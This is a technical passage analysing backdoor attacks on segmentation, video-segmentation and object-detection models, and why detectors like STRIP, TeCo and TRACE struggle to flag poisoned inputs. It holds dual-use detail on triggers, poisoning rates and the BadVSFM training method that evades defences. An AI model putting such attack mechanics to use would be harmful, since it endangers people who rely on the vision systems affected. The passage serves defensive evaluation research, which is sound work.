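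General-purpose chatbots could spot the patch too. In 2025, Abbasi and colleagues asked three of them whether training samples showed signs of a backdoor attack. ChatGPT flagged 80 per cent of the IBA samples, Copilot 60 per cent and Gemini 100 per cent, but none flagged any FGBA or ConSeg samples. The round percentages suggest a very small test, and Abbasi and colleagues don't report how often the chatbots flagged clean samples.

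Zhang and colleagues didn't test frequency detection on BadSeg's faint shapes, and its performance there is harder to predict. A faint circle still has an edge, but a much weaker one. In their measurements, the mean squared change to the pixels is about 39 times smaller for O2B than for IBA, and nearly 600 times smaller for the instance-level attack. Printed triggers might also be harder to find than pasted ones, because a camera softens their edges along with everything else in the scene.

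Natural-object triggers pose a more basic problem because the image may contain no trace of editing. FGBA doesn't alter the image, so an AUC near 50 per cent is to be expected. ConSeg pastes in an object, and its AUC of 55 per cent may reflect faint seams around the cut-out or just noise. A real motorcycle parked in the street would have no seams, and Abbasi and colleagues found that other motorcycles also activate the backdoor.

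Better image analysis cannot fully solve this, because the same photograph of a motorcycle can be harmless to one model and trigger a backdoor in another. A detector that sees only the photograph could catch the attack by flagging every motorcycle, but it would also flag the harmless ones. To screen inputs, a detector has to examine the model as well.

Some evidence from classifiers suggests that features can reveal natural triggers. Ma and colleagues tested Beatrix on a CIFAR-10 model that labelled a picture as "bird" whenever it combined an aeroplane and a car. Beatrix caught 92 per cent of these pictures at a false positive rate of 5 per cent. Abbasi and colleagues didn't run Beatrix on ConSeg, so it isn't yet known whether a motorcycle trigger leaves a similar trace in a segmentation model.

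## What the published detection figures show

As noted earlier, the AUC columns for TeCo and Beatrix in the 2026 benchmark don't hold true AUCs. The benchmark's tables give three or four figures for each test, which is enough to work out what the columns do hold and, in most cases, how many images each detector flagged. Zhang and colleagues did not publish these counts, so the ones below are reconstructed from the figures in the tables.

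### Balanced accuracy under another name

If someone calculates an AUC from a detector's yes-or-no flags instead of its scores, only one threshold is left, with one recall, R, and one false positive rate, F. The curve becomes two straight lines, one from (0, 0) to (F, R) and one from there to (1, 1), and the area under them is

FR/2 + (1 − F)(R + 1)/2 = (R + 1 − F)/2

This is balanced accuracy. The documentation for scikit-learn, a widely used Python machine learning library, gives the same identity. The library's function for drawing the curve accepts yes-or-no decisions as well as scores, so it is easy to pass it decisions by mistake. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, warns that areas calculated this way can mislead because a yes-or-no predictor has only one threshold.

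An "AUC" calculated from the flags can differ greatly from the true AUC. The ten invented scores in the first section have a true AUC of 0.72 at any threshold. The "AUC" calculated from their flags is 0.7 at a threshold of 0.5, 0.6 at a threshold of 0.75, and 0.5 when the threshold is too high to flag anything.

TeCo's AUC column fits this pattern. TeCo flagged no triggered inputs at the strictest threshold, and its AUC is exactly 0.5 for all nine attacks, as it must be if R and F are both zero. Beatrix's AUC column also fits. It equals Beatrix's accuracy, which is the same as balanced accuracy when the two groups are equal in size.

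At least one AUC in this literature doesn't have this problem. The frequency detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested on ConSeg had an AUC of 55 per cent but didn't correctly flag any poisoned samples. Its balanced accuracy therefore can't have been above 50 per cent, so they must have calculated the AUC from scores rather than flags.

### Reconstructing the STRIP counts

The benchmark gives results for only one threshold per attack, so STRIP's column looks normal at first. Readers can test whether the column also contains balanced accuracy by assuming that it does and checking whether the other figures agree.

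For HBA, the published accuracy is 0.478, the recall is 0.0257 and the AUC is 0.4492. If the last figure is balanced accuracy, STRIP left 2 × 0.4492 − 0.0257 = 0.8727 of the clean images unflagged. Accuracy is the average of recall and this share, weighted by the size of each group. If p is the proportion of test images with a trigger, then

0.0257p + 0.8727(1 − p) = 0.478

and p is 0.466, or 233 images out of 500. Zhang and colleagues describe the test as 250 clean and 250 poisoned images.

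The same calculation for OFBA, O2O and O2B also gives 233 triggered images, to within a tenth of an image each time, which makes the first result less likely to be a coincidence. The calculated numbers of flagged images also come out whole. IBA, B2O and B2B give different splits, again in whole numbers.

| Attack | Triggered images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| HBA | 6 of 233 (2.6%) | 34 of 267 (12.7%) |
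| OFBA | 4 of 233 (1.7%) | 14 of 267 (5.2%) |
| IBA | 10 of 241 (4.1%) | 32 of 259 (12.4%) |
| O2O | 25 of 233 (10.7%) | 68 of 267 (25.5%) |
| O2B | 20 of 233 (8.6%) | 22 of 267 (8.2%) |
| B2O | 20 of 203 (9.9%) | 19 of 297 (6.4%) |
| B2B | 6 of 168 (3.6%) | 20 of 332 (6.0%) |

The reconstructed counts for TeCo can also be checked against its F1, which the benchmark reports but the reconstruction doesn't use. For O2B at the loosest threshold, the reconstruction has TeCo flagging 176 of 460 triggered images and 88 of 540 clean ones. Those counts give an F1 of 0.4862, the published value. The F1 matches for the same seven attacks at both thresholds where TeCo flagged anything, so coincidence is very unlikely.

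The STRIP results should therefore be read differently from the earlier account, which treated the column as a true AUC. O2O's 0.43 measures detection at one threshold, not how well STRIP ranks all 500 images, so the range of 0.45 to 0.55 expected from random ranking doesn't apply to it. Dropping the assumption of 250 clean images also removes the negative false positive rates, which were impossible.

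For five of the seven attacks, STRIP flagged triggered images less often than clean ones. The gaps for OFBA and B2B are small enough to be due to chance, or nearly so. But if the trigger made no difference and the two groups were otherwise alike, a gap as large as HBA's or O2O's would appear less than once in 10,000 tests, and one as large as IBA's about once in 1,000. So for these three attacks, something made STRIP less likely to flag triggered images than clean ones.

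### Scenes that cannot carry the attack

The group sizes may be uneven because an attacker who relabels cars can only use images that contain cars. If Zhang and colleagues picked 250 images at random to receive the trigger, left those with no suitable victim unchanged, and counted them as clean, the triggered group would be smaller than 250 by an amount that depends on the victim class.

| Attack | Victim class | Triggered images in STRIP test (250 stated) | Triggered images in TeCo test (500 stated) |
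|---|---|---|---|
| HBA, OFBA, O2O, O2B | car | 233 (93%) | 460 (92%) |
| IBA | car | 241 (96%) | 482 (96%) |
| B2O | road | 203 (81%) | 397 (79%) |
| B2B | sidewalk | 168 (67%) | 332 (66%) |

(The victim class for the three older attacks is an assumption. The benchmark describes them only as object-to-background attacks.)

The proportions are nearly the same in the two tests, and most are plausible for driving photographs. Nearly all such photographs would show a car, and perhaps two-thirds a sidewalk. B2O's proportion is harder to explain, because almost every driving photograph shows road, but the attack may need a clear stretch of it for the trigger. It is also unclear why IBA's count is slightly higher than those of the other car attacks.

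If this is what happened, the two groups differ in more than the trigger. In the car attacks, the 17 rejected images would have joined the clean group, and about 17 of the 250 ordinary clean images would also have no usable car. That makes about 34 of the 267 clean images without one, while every triggered image would have one. (HBA's 34 flagged clean images are probably a different set that happens to be the same size.) STRIP would tend to flag these emptier streets first because of their low entropy, as may have happened with ConSeg.

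For HBA, this could account for the whole gap. STRIP flagged 34 clean images, but at the rate for triggered images it would have flagged only about seven. O2O is harder to explain because STRIP flagged 68 clean images. If these included all 34 scenes without cars, STRIP also flagged 34 of the 233 clean scenes with cars, or 15 per cent. The rate for triggered images was 11 per cent, and chance could explain a difference of that size.

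The entropy plots also fit this explanation better than one in which the trigger itself raises entropy. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, the whole triggered curve would have to sit about 0.8 standard deviations above the clean one to produce HBA's counts. A shift that large should be easy to see, but Zhang and colleagues describe the two distributions as nearly the same. A few dozen unusually easy scenes at the low end of the clean curve would be much harder to notice.

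Even if scene content explains the reversed result, STRIP would face the same imbalance on the road. A car using the model also drives down empty streets, but an attacker who wants cars to vanish needs cars in view. STRIP would therefore raise many of its false alarms in scenes where there was nothing to attack.

### The same scenes with and without the trigger

A paired test would show whether scene content is responsible. The tester picks only scenes that can carry the attack, makes a copy of each with the trigger added, and runs the detector on both versions. Both groups then have the same cars, weather and lighting, so any consistent difference in score must come from the trigger.

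With yes-or-no flags, only the scenes where the two versions get different results help show whether the trigger has an effect. Suppose that out of 233 scenes, STRIP flags 12 only with the trigger and 10 only without it. The trigger then has no clear effect, however many scenes STRIP flags both times. If the numbers were 30 and 5, the trigger would clearly be making STRIP flag more scenes, because a fair coin would give a split that uneven less than once in 10,000 tries. With the raw scores, the tester could also measure how much the trigger changes each image's score.

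For the benchmark, this would mean running each existing model on a few hundred more images, with no new training. If O2O's triggered images still had higher entropy than their own clean copies, the trigger, not the scene content, would be making the model less certain. If the gap vanished, the choice of test images would explain the reversal.

The paired test measures only the effect of the trigger. It can't replace a test on ordinary clean images, because the false positive rate in use depends on all the scenes a car passes, including those with no victim.

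Selection can leave very few test images. When Abbasi and colleagues moved ConSeg's trigger 230 pixels from its training position, only two images qualified, which they note may have inflated the attack success rate for that position.

### Two attacks that do not fit

The reconstruction fails for the instance-level and conditional attacks. TeCo's figures for these attacks are inconsistent at the loosest threshold. The published accuracies imply the false positive rates given earlier, 12 and 13 per cent, but the AUC column implies 15 and 16 per cent. A test set of 460 triggered and 540 clean images cannot produce the published recall in either case.

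The figures for the other two detectors have similar problems. STRIP's accuracy of 0.547 on the conditional attack would mean 273.5 correct answers out of 500, and no whole-number counts of images could produce its figures for the instance-level attack. As noted earlier, Beatrix's main-class accuracies for both attacks can't come from a single run of 200 images.

Zhang and colleagues may have averaged several runs for these two attacks. That would explain Beatrix's accuracies. It would not explain TeCo's contradiction if every run had the same group sizes, because the averages would still satisfy the equation that links accuracy, recall and balanced accuracy. The group sizes may have changed between runs, or there may have been a copying error. Until someone publishes the counts, the recall figures for these two attacks deserve less weight than those for the other seven.

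### What small samples can show

With only 100 images in each group, Beatrix's best result, a recall of 55 per cent on B2B, has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 45 to 64 per cent. The interval is 6 to 17 per cent for its recall of 10 per cent on IBA, and zero to about 4 per cent for its recall of zero on HBA with the main class.

These intervals are narrow enough to rule out a detector that works well, but too wide to distinguish a weak detector from a useless one. A test needs about 435 images in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference between a recall of 10 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent. TeCo's tests were about that large, and STRIP's were roughly half that size.

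The larger tests give some firm results. TeCo's recall for O2B at the loosest threshold has an interval of 34 to 43 per cent, and its false positive rate has an interval of 13 to 20 per cent. These intervals are far apart, so TeCo's flags are related to something in the triggered images, although scene content might again be part of the reason.

All these intervals account only for the choice of test images. The benchmark doesn't measure variation between training runs, so the true uncertainty is wider by an unknown amount.

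### No check on a classifier

None of the published tests tries an adapted detector on a case where it should succeed. Zhang and colleagues rewrote STRIP, TeCo and Beatrix for segmentation but don't report running their versions on an image classifier with an ordinary patch trigger, where the original detectors work well. Without that check, a poor result could be due to segmentation itself, how the detectors were adapted, or a bug in the code.

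If the code reversed the comparison, for example, STRIP would flag the images with the highest entropy and could flag more clean images than triggered ones. This is unlikely to explain the benchmark's results, because the entropy plots would still show a strong signal. Testing the same code on a CIFAR-10 classifier could rule it out directly. If the code caught nearly every triggered image, as the original STRIP did, the implementation would be sound.

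A useful intermediate test would be to run STRIP on an attack that relabels every pixel, such as the early "wall" attack from Li and colleagues, because averaging over pixels can't dilute its effect. If STRIP detected that attack but missed O2B, the likely reason would be O2B's small victim region. If it missed both, the cause would have to be something else, such as the way blending affects a segmentation model.

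The STRIP plot for IBA from Abbasi and colleagues is the closest thing to a control, because it suggests that their version of STRIP can respond to at least one segmentation backdoor.

### Thresholds with a guaranteed false positive rate

The reconstructed counts also show a problem with STRIP's calibration. Its false positive rate ranges from 5 per cent for OFBA to 25 per cent for O2O. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold by percentile, so a single target should have given about the same rate for every attack. Either the target varied, or the images used to set the threshold differed from the clean test images.

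Xian, Wang and colleagues, in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses* (2023), offer a way to set a threshold with a guarantee. Suppose higher scores are more suspicious, the defender has n clean images, and the false positive rate must not exceed α. The method places the threshold λ where the share of clean scores at or below it is

F̂(λ) = 1 − α + √(log(2/δ) / 2n)

Here δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails because the n images happened to be unrepresentative. The square-root term is a safety margin that shrinks as n grows.

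When α and δ are both 5 per cent, 1,000 clean images (the default used by Xian and colleagues) give a margin of 0.043, so the threshold is the 99.3rd percentile instead of the 95th. At these settings, the guarantee needs at least 738 images, because with fewer the formula gives a percentile above 100. With 250 images, the lowest false positive rate the method can guarantee is 8.6 per cent.

The margin is large partly because the formula covers every possible threshold. A defender who decides in advance to flag only images that score above all n clean ones needs far fewer clean images. The chance that this rule has a false positive rate above 5 per cent is 0.95ⁿ, which drops below 5 per cent at 59 images. This threshold is very strict, so it will usually lower recall.

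Both calculations assume that the clean images and the future ones are independent draws from the same source. Driving video breaks this assumption. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so 1,000 frames from one trip may amount to a few dozen independent scenes. Driving conditions also change, so a threshold set in city traffic may not work on a motorway at night. Xian and colleagues further require scores that vary continuously, but TeCo's severity-based scores take a limited set of values, so different images can have the same score.

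The guarantee covers only clean images, so a detector that flagged 5 per cent of images at random would also meet a 5 per cent limit on false positives. As Xian and colleagues point out, the defender has never seen the triggered inputs and cannot prove anything about recall without making assumptions about them.

### What remains of the ranking evidence

Recall was poor for almost every attack at the thresholds Zhang and colleagues tested. The published figures give little evidence of whether the detectors rank triggered images above clean ones, because one point on the ROC curve barely constrains the rest of it. For example, STRIP's counts for HBA are compatible with a true AUC anywhere from 0.02 to 0.88, depending on how the scores are arranged on either side of the threshold.

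The evidence on ranking therefore comes mainly from the density plots, which show how the clean and triggered scores are distributed. For STRIP the curves nearly coincide, which implies a true AUC fairly close to 0.5. For TeCo, Zhang and colleagues describe heavy overlap, which can occur with an AUC further from 0.5. For example, two bell curves of equal width that share 80 per cent of their area give an AUC of 0.64.

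TeCo's result for O2B may be such a case. If the scores were bell-shaped, the counts at its two looser thresholds would correspond to AUCs of about 0.69 and 0.63, both a little above the highest figure in the published column, 0.61. TeCo's scores would then contain some signal, but it would still be too weak to use alone. There are no density plots for Beatrix, so how well it ranks images is unknown. The scores from the existing tests would be enough to calculate a true AUC for all three detectors.

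## Why clean and poisoned scores overlap

Zhang and colleagues argue that the detectors fail because a segmentation attack changes labels in only part of an image, which leaves no image-wide anomaly strong enough to detect, whereas a classifier attack changes the label of the whole image. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. None of their detector experiments varies the size of the relabelled region while holding the rest of the attack fixed, and they don't report how much of the image each victim class covers.

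### A small region in a large average

Suppose a detector scores every pixel and averages the results to get the image's score. The trigger raises the scores in the victim region by d on average and doesn't change the scores elsewhere. If the victim region covers a fraction f of the image, the image's score rises by f × d.

Suppose also that clean images' scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and that triggered images' scores follow the same curve moved up by f × d. The difference between a random triggered score and a random clean one is then normal too, with mean f × d and standard deviation s√2. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

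AUC = Φ(f d / (s√2))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

The table uses invented values of d = 0.8 and s = 0.15, so the trigger's effect on a victim pixel is more than five times the spread of the image scores.

| Share of the image relabelled (f) | AUC | Recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.52 | 6% |
| 5% | 0.57 | 8% |
| 10% | 0.65 | 13% |
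| 20% | 0.77 | 28% |
| 50% | 0.97 | 85% |
| 100% | above 0.999 | above 99.9% |

A classifier corresponds to the last row because its single label is its whole output. With these values, the victim region would have to cover about a third of the image for the AUC to reach 0.9.

The overlap requires both a small victim region and large natural differences between scenes. If pixel scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.5, their average over 524,288 pixels would have a standard deviation of only 0.0007, and a shift of 0.04 would be unmistakable. But neighbouring pixels vary together, and some whole scenes are harder than others, for example at night or in rain. A standard deviation of 0.15 is what an average of about 11 independent pixels would have. The same attack might be easy to detect with a fixed camera in constant light.

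Real attacks also miss some victim pixels. If the trigger changes only a share a of them, the shift becomes f × a × d. With HBA's ASR of 0.18 as a, the AUC in the 5 per cent row drops from 0.57 to 0.51. The relevant ASR is the one on the images that the detector scores, which are blends for STRIP and corrupted copies for TeCo.

Lad and Mueller (2023), in *Estimating label quality and errors in semantic segmentation data via any model*, met a similar problem when they looked for annotators' mistakes. They scored each pixel by the probability a model gave its annotated class. They argued that an image's mean score may be too sensitive to ordinary variation in the correctly labelled regions, which usually cover most of the image. They instead used a "soft minimum", a weighted average in which a pixel with score p has weight exp((1 − p)/0.1), so the lowest-scoring pixels dominate.

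Suppose 5 per cent of the pixels in one mask are wrongly labelled and score 0.05, while the rest score 0.95. A correct mask for a harder scene scores 0.90 everywhere. The mean scores are 0.905 and 0.90, so the correct mask looks slightly worse. The soft minimums are 0.05 and 0.90, which correctly rank the faulty mask lower. In tests on computer-generated street scenes, Lad and Mueller found the soft minimum particularly effective at finding masks with missing, swapped or badly drawn labels. However, their model had not trained on the images it scored. A model that has learnt a backdoor would predict the wrong labels whenever the trigger is present, so the wrongly labelled pixels would no longer score low.

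Adversarial attacks, by contrast, leave the training data alone and add a faint, computed disturbance to an image to make a normal model fail. *Uncertainty-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) reports that entropy behaves differently on clean and disturbed images, and that very basic classifiers using it reached average detection accuracies of up to 100 per cent. A follow-up, *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), describes this approach as using aggregated uncertainty measures. Image-level summaries of entropy can therefore work on segmentation models.

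Many adversarial attacks alter every pixel and can corrupt much of the label map, so f can be far larger than the share that a few cars would cover. They may also make the model much less certain than a backdoor does, which would raise d. The contrast therefore fits the dilution account but doesn't isolate the effect of area.

### Victim pixels that look normal

For entropy, d may be close to zero, although the dilution model assumes it is large. Brosch and Maag describe a backdoor as a transfer of probability from the victim class to the target class. Suppose a model gives a clean car pixel probabilities of 0.95 for car, 0.04 for road and 0.01 for a third class, so the entropy is 0.32 bits. If the trigger swaps the values for car and road, the label changes but the entropy stays the same, because entropy doesn't depend on which class has which probability.

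A weaker trigger might move only half as much probability and leave car and road at 0.495 each. The entropy then rises to 1.07 bits, whereas STRIP looks for low entropy. If entropy rises at some pixels in an image and falls at others, the average might hardly change, or it might rise. Enlarging the victim region wouldn't fix either problem.

For STRIP, which scores blended images, d is large only if the backdoor survives the blending and the clean car pixels become uncertain.

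Clean and poisoned samples can also overlap in training loss. Early in training, a car pixel labelled as road should have a higher loss than a correctly labelled one, but the two losses may be about equal once the model has learnt the backdoor. ABL needs a period in which the poisoned images have the lower loss, and the benchmark's loss plots show no clear sign of one.

Clean and poisoned image scores can overlap because a large d covers only a small region and is diluted by averaging over the image, or because d is near zero. Both produce the same curves, so the published scores don't show which is the cause. Scoring smaller regions could overcome dilution, but if d is near zero, a detector has to measure something else, such as the victim-class evidence that can survive in a model's internal features.

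### Attacks on the same victim class

Some pairs of attacks in the benchmark allow a rough test of the area explanation. O2O and O2B both relabel every car, and each has 460 triggered images in the reconstructed test sets. At the loosest threshold, TeCo detected 17 per cent of triggered inputs for O2O and 38 per cent for O2B, with false positive rates of 17 and 16 per cent. If area determined the result, recall would be about equal for the two attacks.

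The O2O and O2B attacks differ in their target classes and their triggers, and either difference could affect how the model reacts to corruption. Zhang and colleagues used a triangle at an opacity of 0.6 for O2O and a circle at 0.4 for O2B, both an eighth as wide as the car. TeCo detects O2B better even though its trigger is fainter, so a more visible trigger doesn't explain the better detection.

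This comparison rules out area as the whole explanation, but it provides little evidence about dilution in STRIP or ABL, because TeCo's mIoU comparison depends less on the size of the victim region.

The instance-level attack is a more direct test of the area explanation. It uses the same classes as O2B but relabels one car instead of all of them, and its ASR is nearly as high (0.91 against 0.94). TeCo's recall was 21 per cent for one car and 38 per cent for all cars, which is consistent with the explanation. STRIP's recall was about the same for both, at 9.2 and 8.6 per cent, but it was so close to chance that it had little room to get worse.

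The instance-level figures are among those that contradict each other. The mean squared change to the pixels is also about 15 times smaller for the instance-level attack than for the other attack, so TeCo may be responding to how much the trigger changes the pixels instead of to the relabelled area.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a version that attacks three cars, with an ASR of 0.92. They could run the detectors on the one-car, three-car and all-car versions and plot each image's score against the area relabelled. To separate the effect of area from the effect of the number of triggers, they could add the same number of triggers to images with small cars and images with large cars.

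STRIP and TeCo did no better on B2B, which relabels background, but this is only limited evidence against dilution because the relabeled region may still be small. Background classes together fill most of a street scene, but the sidewalk alone may be a thin strip at the side. B2O doesn't provide a large region either, because its victim pixels are only the patch of road where the false car should appear.

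### Similar classes, context and the lack of a reference class

Scores may also overlap because the attacker chooses classes that already have similar features in the model. Zhang and colleagues average the features of all the pixels in each class and measure the distance between these averages. They attack pairs with close averages because these attacks tend to succeed more often. Moving a pixel's features only a short way, such as from car to road, might also leave a smaller change for a detector to find.

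The table sets their distances for the main model beside TeCo's results at the loosest threshold.

| Attack | Relabelling | Distance between classes | TeCo recall | TeCo false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O2B | car to road | 0.074 | 38% | 16% |
| B2O | road to car | 0.074 | 12% | 15% |
| B2B | sidewalk to road | 0.189 | 14% | 17% |
| O2O | car to person | 0.192 | 17% | 17% |

Of the four attacks, TeCo detects only O2B better than chance, though O2B should be among the hardest to detect if similarity hid the attack. TeCo does no better than chance on B2O, which uses the same two classes in the opposite direction. Similarity alone therefore can't explain these results.

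The distances are also a crude measure, because averaging hides the variation within a class and the values depend on the model. On DeepLabV3, car and road are 0.159 apart, almost the same as sidewalk and road at 0.157.

A better test would keep car as the victim class and change only the target. Zhang and colleagues have already trained such models for 11 background target classes, including sky, which they describe as semantically distant from car. The ASRs are between 0.91 and 0.94. Because the victim region is the same in every case, running the detectors on these models would show how much the choice of target matters.

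Context may also make a backdoor look like normal behaviour. Even in a clean model, an object at the roadside can legitimately influence the label of a car, and a trigger works through the same mechanism. Disturbing one part of an image can therefore change labels elsewhere with or without a trigger, which makes long-range influence a less reliable warning sign for a detector.

How far a trigger's influence reaches depends on how the attacker trained the backdoor. In models trained at a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, Lan and colleagues moved the trigger from within 60 pixels of the victim to 120–150 pixels away. The attack success rate fell from 55 to 9 per cent for the version of IBA trained with the trigger beside the victim, but hardly changed for the version trained with random labels. A corruption that damages the scene between trigger and victim might therefore affect these two backdoors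 very differently, even though both relabel cars as road.

Abbasi and colleagues argue that ordinary segmentation backdoors are harder to plant because simply replacing a victim's labels contradicts what the model has learnt about which classes appear together. Their attack, ConSeg, makes a few exceptions in the victim region to imitate the target's usual surroundings. Its ASR rose when these exceptions came from four or five classes instead of one to three, which supports the argument. A relabelling that fits its context better might also produce a less unusual response from the model.

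The entropy plots are consistent with this, since STRIP separated clean and triggered inputs for IBA but hardly at all for ConSeg. Both attacks apparently relabel the same classes under the default settings, so the size of the victim region is unlikely to explain the difference. But IBA's trigger is an artificial picture and ConSeg's is a natural object, so the plots can't show whether the trigger or the context is responsible.

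Finally, a segmentation detector has no single class to use as a reference, and the Beatrix results showed that choosing one class for each scene doesn't make up for this. A fairer test would compare each region with clean regions of its predicted class, so a car labelled as road would be compared with real road.

### A video model that separates clean and triggered frames

Overlapping scores don't prove that a model treats clean and triggered images alike. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models*, studied a backdoor that separates the two inside the model and still survives standard defences. (They are a different group from the one behind the 2026 benchmark.)

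The BadVSFM attack mainly targets SAM2, a model that follows an object through a video after a user marks it with a point, a box or a mask. SAM2 outputs a mask of the object in each frame but doesn't assign it a class. BadVSFM makes the object disappear from SAM2's output when a trigger is in view. Its attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered frames in which the output mask is empty.

Ordinary poisoning hardly worked. With a BadNets patch and a poisoning rate of 5 per cent, the ASR on DAVIS, a set of 150 videos, was 3.5 per cent for point prompts and zero for the other two kinds. A clean model scored 2.1 per cent for point prompts. BadVSFM therefore begins by training the model's encoder, f, which turns a frame into features. With f′ as the encoder of a clean model, the training minimises

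L = average over triggered frames of ‖f(x) − f′(x_target)‖² + average over clean frames of ‖f(x) − f′(x)‖²

This loss pulls the features of all triggered frames towards those of one image chosen by the attacker, x_target, and keeps the features of clean frames where they were. A second stage trains the decoder, which draws the mask, to output nothing when it receives the triggered features. The attack success rate (ASR) for point prompts was 93 per cent with both stages and 3.9 per cent without the encoder stage.

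As evidence of separation, Zhang, Sun and colleagues compared the encoder's gradients (the directions in which training would adjust it) for the same frames with and without the trigger. The cosine of the angle between two gradients is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It was negative for 95.2 per cent of pairs under BadVSFM, with a mean of −0.21, and for 4.8 per cent under ordinary BadNets training. Under BadVSFM, the encoder's attention maps for triggered frames also peaked at the patch, while adding the patch barely changed the BadNets maps. Neither test directly measures the distance between features, but the loss function trains the model to keep them apart.

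They then tried five defences on SAM2. Three are meant to repair the model: fine-tuning, pruning and PGBD, which works on its internal activations. The other two are STRIP and Spectral Signatures, which looks for training examples whose features stand out along the main direction of variation. The table gives the ASR for each kind of prompt, using the strongest setting of fine-tuning and pruning.

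| Defence | Point | Box | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 92.2% | 48.3% |
| Fine-tuning on 10% of the clean data | 97.8% | 98.4% | 44.1% |
| Pruning 30 channels | 98.2% | 96.6% | 42.4% |
| PGBD | 91.5% | 91.9% | 45.3% |
| Spectral Signatures | 97.9% | 88.8% | 53.2% |
| STRIP | 97.9% | 92.2% | 53.0% |

No defence lowered the ASR by more than six percentage points, and several raised it. Some of these changes may be noise, since another test of the same undefended attack gave an ASR of 42.7 per cent for mask prompts instead of 48.3.

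The failure of Spectral Signatures is surprising, because BadVSFM gathers all the triggered frames around one point in feature space. But Zhang, Sun and colleagues report no recall, false positive rate or AUC for either detector, so we can't tell how many poisoned frames each one found. The final ASR is a poor substitute, because the ASR for point prompts was still 91.5 per cent when they poisoned only 2 per cent of the data. If 5 per cent of the data were poisoned, a filter could remove 61 per cent of the poisoned frames and no clean ones, leave a poisoning rate of 2 per cent, and hardly affect the attack.

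The filtered models may also have been trained or evaluated differently from the others. With point prompts, the mIoU on clean videos was 0.83 after STRIP filtering, compared with 0.56 for the undefended model and 0.64 for the model trained on clean data. Removing a few poisoned frames shouldn't make a model much better than one trained on clean data.

The study therefore shows that a backdoor can leave a strong internal trace and survive these defences, but it doesn't show that the detectors' scores overlapped. Its attacker also controls the training process and deliberately creates the separation. The attackers in the 2026 benchmark only poison data, and nobody has measured how far apart the resulting models place clean and triggered images. A simple classifier could test this if it were trained on the encoder's features for the same scenes with and without the trigger. If it could tell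 them apart in new scenes, the features would contain information that the existing scores fail to capture.

The video experiments offer some support for TeCo's premise that different corruptions affect a backdoor unevenly. The ASR for point prompts was 92 per cent without corruption, 98 per cent after heavy JPEG compression and 74 per cent after local motion blur. However, heavy compression could make even a clean model lose the object and output an empty mask, and the results don't include a clean model under the same compression for comparison.

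### Scoring only the victim region

The most informative missing experiment is to score only the true victim region. A tester could use the original mask to find the victim pixels, here the cars, and average STRIP's entropy map over them with and without the trigger. This wouldn't be a usable detector, since a defender doesn't know which region the attacker has chosen, but it would show whether there is a signal in that region that averaging over the whole image hides.

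In the dilution model, restricting the score to the victim region sets f to 1. Scores probably vary more over small regions than over whole images, so s would also rise. Even if s tripled to 0.45 in the earlier example, the AUC would be 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the whole image.

If the AUC for the victim region stayed near 0.5, dilution would not be the main cause. The ASR on the blended images would then show whether blending had deactivated the backdoor.

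If the AUC is high, the tester should run the same images through a model trained on clean data, because O2B and O2O put the trigger on the car and its shape alone might affect the score. The tester should also score regions of the same size elsewhere in the image. If those scores separated clean from poisoned images equally well, the trigger would be affecting the whole scene, and a small victim region couldn't explain the overlap.

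For STRIP, this requires only the existing models and their entropy maps. TeCo would need a new rule, such as recording the severity at which most labels in the victim region change. Applying that rule to O2O and O2B would show whether TeCo's results differ because of the car pixels or the rest of the scene.

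## Detectors that use spatial information

*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* introduced TRACE for object detectors, which draw a labelled box around each object and give each box a confidence between 0 and 1. TRACE checks each object separately, so a trigger's effect on one object isn't averaged out over the whole image. It screens inputs to a running model and needs only the model's output and some unrelated pictures from the internet.

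### Changing the background and pasting in an object

Backdoors make object detectors report false objects, miss real ones, or do both at once, as when a detector labels a dog as a person. TRACE makes one measurement for each effect.

TRACE finds false objects by changing the background. A model's confidence in an ordinary object depends on the surroundings, so it is higher for a car on a road than for the same car in the sky. Its confidence in a trigger that appeared in all kinds of scenes during training depends on them much less. TRACE faintly blends the input with 30 other scenes, one at a time, and calculates the variance of each object's confidence. In a demonstration with 50 backgrounds, the variance was only 0.008 for a trigger that the model classified as a person. The image's score is the lowest variance among its objects. Confidence in stop signs also stays steady because they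 look the same everywhere, so TRACE ignores objects that resemble a reference picture of their class.

When a trigger hides an object, the model draws no box around it, so there is no confidence to measure. For this case, TRACE pastes a stop sign into the image at many positions. In a clean image, the model detects the sign almost anywhere. Near a trigger that hides objects, the model's confidence in the sign drops sharply, then recovers when the sign covers the trigger. Covering the trigger can also make the hidden objects reappear. TRACE combines both kinds of change into one number per position and takes the variance over positions.

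With B as the variance across backgrounds and F as the variance across positions, the detection score is

score = σ(F) − σ(B), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

A high score is suspicious. The table uses invented variances:

| Image | B | F | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.060 | 0.02 | −0.010 |
| Trigger creates a false person | 0.008 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| Trigger hides a car | 0.050 | 0.30 | 0.062 |

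Because σ always rises with t, a threshold of zero flags an image exactly when F is larger than B. TRACE can use that threshold when the defender has no data to calibrate it on.

### TRACE against adapted classification detectors

The tests covered seven attacks, each with a success rate above 90 per cent. The table shows the average AUC on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, for three object detectors.

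| Method | YOLOv5 | DETR | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 0.900 | 0.824 | 0.849 |
| Detector Cleanse | 0.657 | 0.635 | 0.633 |
| TeCo | 0.578 | 0.569 | 0.597 |
| Frequency detection | 0.553 | 0.553 | 0.553 |
| STRIP | 0.539 | 0.533 | 0.554 |
| SCALE-UP | 0.469 | 0.471 | 0.457 |

Detector Cleanse is an older method for object detectors that resembles STRIP and requires knowing the type of attack. SCALE-UP multiplies the pixel values and checks whether the predictions stay the same.

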